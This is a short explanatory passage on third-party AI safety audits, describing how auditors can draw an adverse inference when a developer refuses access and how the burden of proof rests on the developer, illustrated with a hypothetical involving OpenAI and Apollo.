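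If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence. Under a graded bar the developer has the burden of proof, so even a good reason for secrecy can't replace missing evidence. If OpenAI withheld the records behind a safety claim to protect its intellectual property, Apollo could accept the reason and still report that OpenAI hadn't proved the claim.
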